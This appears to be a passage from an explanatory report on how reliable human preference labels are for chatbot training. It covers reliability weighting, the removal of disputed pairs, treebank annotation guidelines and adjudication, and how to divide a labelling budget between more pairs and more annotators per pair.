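If some annotators are simply more accurate than others, their votes should count for more. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, propose a method called RGPO that works in three steps:

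1. Apply the Dawid–Skene model to estimate each annotator's error rates and infer a "true" preference for every pair.
2. Discard pairs for which the inferred answer is a tie.
3. Give the remaining pairs more weight in training when reliable annotators agree on them.

With the scaling constant at 1 and five equally reliable annotators, a 5–0 pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 pair gets 0.51, so the disputed pair has 58% as much influence as the unanimous one. Training still pushes the disputed pair's scores apart without limit, though more gently, because the data contain a winner rather than the votes.

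The researchers added RGPO to three methods of training a chatbot, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model. They tested each method with two chatbots, two datasets and three benchmark scores, and RGPO improved 32 of the 36 results. When they trained the Llama chatbot on MultiPref with DPO, adding RGPO raised its win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6%. Gains were much larger with SimPO, a less stable training method, where one score on another benchmark rose from 69.1% to 85.4%. AI judges decide the winners on these benchmarks, so the gains don't show whether RGPO served people with minority tastes better.

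Separating the steps shows where the benefit came from:

| Training on MultiPref | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 43.7% |
| Weighting alone | 42.5% |
| Inferred preferences alone | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 46.6% |
| DPO without the pairs annotators felt least sure about | 45.2% |

Giving disputed pairs less weight did not help by itself. Most of the gain came from the inferred preferences, which also raised the share of MultiPref pairs discarded as ties from 12% under ordinary voting to 29% under RGPO. Part of the benefit may therefore come from dropping difficult pairs, and the simpler filter in the last row achieved about half of the full gain on this benchmark.

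The same doubt applies to the HelpSteer2 results. That dataset does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated all the first-listed ratings as one annotator's, all the second-listed ratings as another's, and so on. They found systematic differences between these positions, but the estimates may not describe the reliability of any real person.

RGPO assumes that each pair has one underlying preference and that annotators who depart from it are less reliable. Huang and colleagues say they do not mean this preference as a single objectively correct answer, but the calculation treats dissent as error. Suppose three annotators with reliability 0.7 prefer a long response and two with reliability 0.5 prefer a short one. Weighting by reliability gives the two 32% of the vote instead of 40%. If the model rated them as unreliable only because they consistently prefer short responses,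 the weighting has reduced the influence of a real minority preference.

### Dropping disputed labels

Removing doubtful labels works best when the labels are mistakes. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with the choices of eight leading reward models. All eight models disagreed with 7% of the labels, and only one to three agreed with another 19%.

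Three people then re-examined a sample. The researchers attributed 64% of the cases where all eight models and at least two of the three people rejected the original label to labelling mistakes. They attributed only 2% of the cases where the three people disagreed with each other to mistakes. Almost all the rest of these disagreements came from differences in taste, criteria or the threshold for calling a response good. So a developer who drops every pair that annotators dispute may remove many differences of opinion and few errors.

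Yeh and colleagues designed an automatic cleaning method around these causes. GPT-4 rated a chatbot trained on the cleaned data as at least as good as one trained on the original data in 77% of comparisons. That figure includes ties, so two equally good chatbots would score above 50%. The method uses existing reward models to find bad labels. If those models share a bias towards long answers, it may reject the labels of annotators who correctly preferred a short one.

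Dropping a disputed pair also means the chatbot must learn how to answer that kind of question from other examples. Annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, many of them over length or refusals. If the remaining pairs mostly favour longer answers, the chatbot may become wordy even where people are divided. If the disagreement was only noise, the developer loses evidence of small but real preferences that more labels would have revealed.

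Zhang and colleagues recommend removing disputed items from general tests of ability as well. They used their rating-prediction model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the judge preferred the complying response every time. Removing such prompts stops the benchmark from penalising deliberate refusals, but developers then need a separate test of whether their chatbot follows its refusal policy.

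## Would the methods of treebank teams make preference labels more reliable?

Dropping disputed labels deals with disagreement after it has happened. Treebank teams also tried to prevent it with detailed rules, training and independent second opinions, and in one case they almost succeeded. In *Specifying a shallow grammatical representation for parsing purposes*, Voutilainen and Järvinen (1995) tested the view that experts cannot agree on the part of speech of several words in every hundred, even after discussion.

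The two researchers, both experts in the annotation scheme, were also the annotators. They worked through about 2,000 words each from a newspaper, a software manual and a science magazine. A program listed the possible analyses of every word, and 41% of words had more than one. Each annotator chose among these analyses alone, with the annotation manual at hand.

The two then went through every difference together and decided whether it came from inattention, a gap in the rules or the lack of a single right answer. If they found a gap, they added a rule to the manual before starting the next text. They followed the same procedure for syntactic roles, such as subject and object.

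| | Parts of speech and word forms | Syntactic roles |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement before discussion | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| Agreement after discussion | 100% | 100% |
| Rules added to the manual | 3 | 7 |
| Words given two analyses | 3 | 32 |

Only the first row measures independent agreement, and it includes many words with just one possible analysis. On the words that required a choice, the annotators agreed about 98% of the time on word forms and 92.5% on syntactic roles. Most of the differences were slips. The 100% figures mean that the annotators resolved every disagreement through discussion, but they could do so by accepting both analyses.

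The scheme itself made agreement easier, because annotators did not have to decide whether a word like "swimming" was a noun or a verb form, a question on which the SUSANNE experts often disagreed. The annotators still had one hard decision to make, whether a phrase like "with a fork" belongs to the verb or a noun. They differed on 5.7% of prepositions in the first text and still on 4.5% in the last.

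Overall disagreement about syntactic roles fell from 4.2% to 2.6% over the three texts. Voutilainen and Järvinen credit the new rules, though practice or easier texts could also have helped.

### Written rules and precedents

Treebank teams add to their guidelines as they settle new cases. The SUSANNE rules, for example, include a list of idioms to be extended as annotators find new ones. A preference team could likewise keep a file of decided pairs. After a dispute over the two necklace answers, it might rule that annotators should prefer the shorter of two accurate answers when the user has given no details, and add the pair to the file as an example.

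Detailed rules can raise agreement even on very subjective questions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
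| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition made no difference, and annotators who received it disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their own view. Telling preference annotators only to choose the more "helpful" response probably makes no difference either.

*LMUnit* (2024) reports a similar effect for pairs of AI responses. Annotators who simply chose the better response had a kappa of 0.04. Another group first checked each response against short tests written for that request, covering accuracy and support from the retrieved documents. Their kappa was 0.52, and they agreed with each other 86% of the time. They chose the response that passed more tests in 89% of cases, so whoever wrote the tests largely determined the labels.

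Annotators also need to share a rubric (a list of scoring criteria). For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people wrote their own rubrics for business cases, working from the same reference solutions. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and any two differed in length by 3.6 criteria on average. When the three graded the same ten AI answers, only 46.7% of their pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other.

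*LegalRewardBench* did use shared rubrics. Legal annotators wrote them from reference answers, and a program or language model then scored the responses. The benchmark includes a pair only if the scores differed clearly and a human checker preferred the higher-scoring response. In a later double-blind check, people agreed on 79.2% of a small sample, or 83.9% without ties. These figures can't show how much the rubrics helped, because the filtering had already removed many of the pairs likely to cause disagreement and there was no comparison group without a rubric.

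*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes having annotators record which guideline they relied on for each label. A team could then see which guidelines cause disputes and find every label affected when one changes. But annotators may choose the label first and then look for a guideline to justify it, a risk the paper acknowledges.

A detailed annotation scheme can slow annotators down. Babarczy and colleagues took more than twice as long per word to tag text by hand under the SUSANNE scheme as the Penn annotators took with a much smaller set of tags.

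Clearer rules can save time, however. *NoSta-D Named Entity Annotation for German* (Benikova, Biemann and Reznicek, 2014) describes a project to mark names in German text. Four annotators helped to refine the guidelines over a series of meetings, and then three new people worked from the written version. Average kappa rose from 0.63 to 0.74, and speed from 120 to 180 sentences an hour. The second group may have been better at the task, but it did well without any training beyond the document.

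### Does the wording of the rules matter?

People may respond to a rule's wording as well as its content. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had ten annotators rate 650 items using differently worded versions of the same instructions. Fleiss' kappa was 0.80, and two other coefficients for the same ratings were 0.71 and 0.63. The paper appears to put the loss from rewording at 0.07, but it gives no separate result for people who all saw the same wording.

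The paper also cites the German names project as evidence that kappa fell from 0.81 to 0.72 after rewording. Benikova and colleagues report neither those figures nor any test of rewording. The evidence that equivalent wordings reduce human agreement is therefore weak.

The evidence for AI judges is much stronger. When Subasic and colleagues gave a judge the same prompt several times, kappa was 0.89. Across five equivalent wordings, it averaged 0.40 in the paper's detailed results, though the figure in the text is 0.24.

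*Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (2025) found that both people and models labelled differently when the instructions changed the set of labels or their format. Typos and reversing the order of the options affected people less than models. A preference team should therefore test its answer options before collecting data and avoid changing them during collection.

### Giving annotators guidelines and tools

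The Skywork-Reward-V2 project tested whether better support for annotators leads to better reward models. Liu and colleagues started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a group of benchmarks. The same annotators then checked three sets of preference pairs, with more help for each set:

| What annotators had | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
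| The same, plus stated attributes and a guideline for each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The attributes covered the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what users would want from a good response.

The three sets contained different pairs. Before the experiment, reward models trained on each set had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.7-point difference between the first two rows may have little to do with the guidelines. The further 2.1 points from the full protocol are harder to explain by differences between the sets.

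That protocol required annotators to search for evidence when a response made factual claims, and to have a language model run any code. Much of the gain may therefore have come from checking which response was correct. Several of the benchmarks also test correctness, so the gain is weak evidence about matters of taste. Liu and colleagues measured scores rather than agreement.

They also tried giving AI judges a form of precedent. Before a judge labelled a new pair, a program found similar pairs that people had already labelled and added them to the prompt. Reward models trained on these labels scored 0.9 points higher than those trained on labels from judges without the examples.

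### Training, second opinions and adjudication

The MIT students trained for two months before they began building their treebank. Preference annotators usually get much less training, and often take a short test instead. For example, the experts who compared research reports had to match the team's answers on at least 16 of 20 practice pairs.

Such a test can exclude careless people, since someone choosing at random would pass less than 1% of the time. But the experts later agreed with each other on only 71.4% of pairs, and if the practice pairs were equally hard, someone who agreed with the team at that rate would pass only about 28% of the time. The test may therefore select people who share the team's taste.

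Independent double annotation is easy to apply to preference labels, but it takes many hours of work. In the German names project, two people marked each of the 31,300 sentences. At 180 sentences an hour, that would take them about 350 hours combined. A third person then checked every sentence, including those on which the first two agreed. Labeling each of the 5,651 pairs of research reports just once, at 10 to 15 minutes per pair, would take between 940 and 1,410 hours.

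A preference team can reduce the cost by asking for a third vote only when the first two differ. The winner is the same as with three votes on every pair. If annotators agree 71.4% of the time, the team needs about 12,900 labels for the research reports instead of 16,953. However, when the first two votes agree, the team doesn't learn whether a third person would have disagreed.

In a treebank, an adjudicator can point to a rule. When two people differ over the length of a response, the third person's choice may only add another taste. It would be more useful to sort disputes as Voutilainen and Järvinen did:

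- **Slips:** if one annotator missed a false statement, the team corrects the label.
- **Gaps in the rules:** if nobody had said whether brevity counts, the team decides and writes the decision down.
- **No single answer:** if both choices are reasonable, the team records both votes.

Discussion alone can produce agreement without showing why people changed their minds. It raised agreement among the annotators for *DeepResearch RewardBench*, but some may have noticed an error while others may have deferred to a confident colleague.

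Review removed some disagreement about syntax, but a reviewer who sees someone else's preference may simply accept it. An independent second label avoids this.

Consistency checks also need adapting. Dickinson and Meurers could search newspaper text for repeated strings of words, but the same pair of AI responses rarely appears twice by chance. A preference team has to repeat some pairs deliberately, and repeating a tenth of them adds 10% to the labelling cost.

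### When agreement rises but the labels are no better

Labels are reliable if people who follow the same instructions give the same labels, and valid if they measure what they are supposed to measure, such as what users want. A rule can make labels more reliable without making them more valid. For example, annotators told to choose the response with more commas would agree almost perfectly, but their labels would not measure what users want.

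*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found a less extreme case among AI judges. The researchers clarified the judges' rubrics without using any human labels. On SummEval, a collection of summaries rated by experts, alpha between the judges rose from 0.577 by at least 0.05, the threshold the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful gain. The increase was larger than when they added random clauses instead, so extra text alone does not explain it.

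Agreement between the judges and the experts barely changed, with an estimated difference of −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On two other datasets, one of health conversations and one of dialogue, the clarified rubrics did not meaningfully raise even the agreement between the judges. Human annotators might respond differently, but the SummEval result shows that a team can't assume its labels have improved just because agreement has gone up.

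In syntax, an arbitrary convention is often harmless. Voutilainen and Järvinen decided that a number between commas after a name, as in "Smith, 42, resigned", modifies the name and is not a second name for the same person. Someone who prefers the other analysis can often convert the labels with a program.

A convention for labelling preferences can affect millions of people. If the guidelines require annotators to always choose the shorter answer, the chatbot will learn to give short answers to users who wanted detail, and no program can recover what the annotators would have chosen without the rule.

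Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A good response should be accurate, refer the user to a doctor when necessary and avoid causing anxiety. Annotators who accept all these principles can still choose different responses because they rank the principles differently. A guideline that fixes the ranking produces agreement by requiring some annotators to apply a ranking they disagree with.

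Buyl and colleagues compare annotators to judges, who also have to weigh conflicting principles. Courts build up precedents gradually, so others can review and correct them. An annotator who clicks "A" records no reasons, and a chatbot trained on such labels can repeat the choice in millions of conversations.

This comparison also supports written guidelines. Without them, somebody's ranking still decides the label, but nobody can see it. In two safety datasets, Buyl and colleagues found that annotators often used their freedom arbitrarily. Röttger and colleagues point out that a written rule at least lets people examine and challenge the view in the data. They recommend that a team decide in advance whether to apply one view or survey many. A survey needs dozens or even hundreds of annotators from the relevant population for each item.

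The objection is weakest for factual questions. Requiring annotators to open a cited source before judging a claim doesn't override anyone's taste, and it makes them more likely to notice a mistake. A reference answer can help for the same reason. On LegalRewardBench, giving GPT-5.2 the reference answer raised its accuracy as a judge from 80.5% to 88.7%, although the labels came from rubrics that annotators had based on those same answers. Factual rules can also be wrong, and a rubric that cites a repealed law would lead careful annotators to agree on the same error.

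Rule-based questions are similar. A company that wants its chatbot to follow a refusal policy needs annotators to apply that policy, whatever they think of it.

Most comparisons mix accuracy and compliance with taste, so a team could ask about each separately. Two trained annotators could check each response for accuracy and compliance under detailed rules, and an adjudicator could resolve their disagreements. A broader group could say which response they prefer, with no rule about length or tone. The developer would still have to decide how much weight to give each judgment, but could publish that decision and change it without collecting new labels.

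### More pairs or more annotators per pair?

A team with a fixed budget has to choose between labelling many pairs once and labelling fewer pairs several times. Suppose it can afford 600 labels on pairs of research reports, which take 100 to 150 hours of work. Suppose also that 90% of experts prefer the shorter report in half of the pairs, and 30% do in the other half. Two experts would then agree 70% of the time, close to the 71.4% in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*.

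If the labels are for training, the model should learn that experts prefer the shorter report 60% of the time on average. With $n$ pairs and $k$ labels on each, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{B + W/k}{n}$$

Here $B$ is the variance between pairs (0.09 in this example) and $W$ is the average variance between labels on the same pair (0.15). Extra labels on a pair reduce only the second part, while extra pairs reduce both.

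If the labels are for scoring, the team might want to know which of two reward models is better. Suppose one picks the more popular report on 80% of pairs and the other on 75%, and they make different choices on 25% of pairs. The team scores both against the majority label:

| Plan for 600 labels | Training: margin of error on the 60% | Scoring: expected gap between models | Scoring: chance that the better model wins |
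|---|---|---|---|
| 600 pairs, one label each | 3.9 points | 3.0 points | 93% |
| 200 pairs, three labels each | 5.2 points | 3.8 points | 86% |
| 120 pairs, five labels each | 6.2 points | 4.1 points | 82% |

One label per pair is best for training and for ranking the two models. Majority votes widen the expected gap between the models, but having fewer pairs makes the measured gap less certain. The calculation assumes that annotators' mistakes have no pattern.

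The team needs several labels per pair to know how close a model is to its ceiling. It could label 300 pairs once and another 60 five times, again using 600 labels. The 60 pairs would usually show whether annotators agree on some pairs and split evenly on others, or disagree at the same rate on every pair, but they could not distinguish the patterns in between. Dividing the labels this way would lower the chance of ranking the two models correctly from 93% to about 88%.

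The best plan for training also depends on what a pair costs before anyone labels it. If preparing one costs as much as $c$ labels, the variance is lowest when

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{cW}{B}}$$

When pairs cost almost nothing, as with responses from existing chat logs, the formula gives less than one label per pair, so the team should collect a single label for each. If an expert has to write a rubric for every pair, and each rubric costs as much as five labels, the best number in this example is about three labels per pair.
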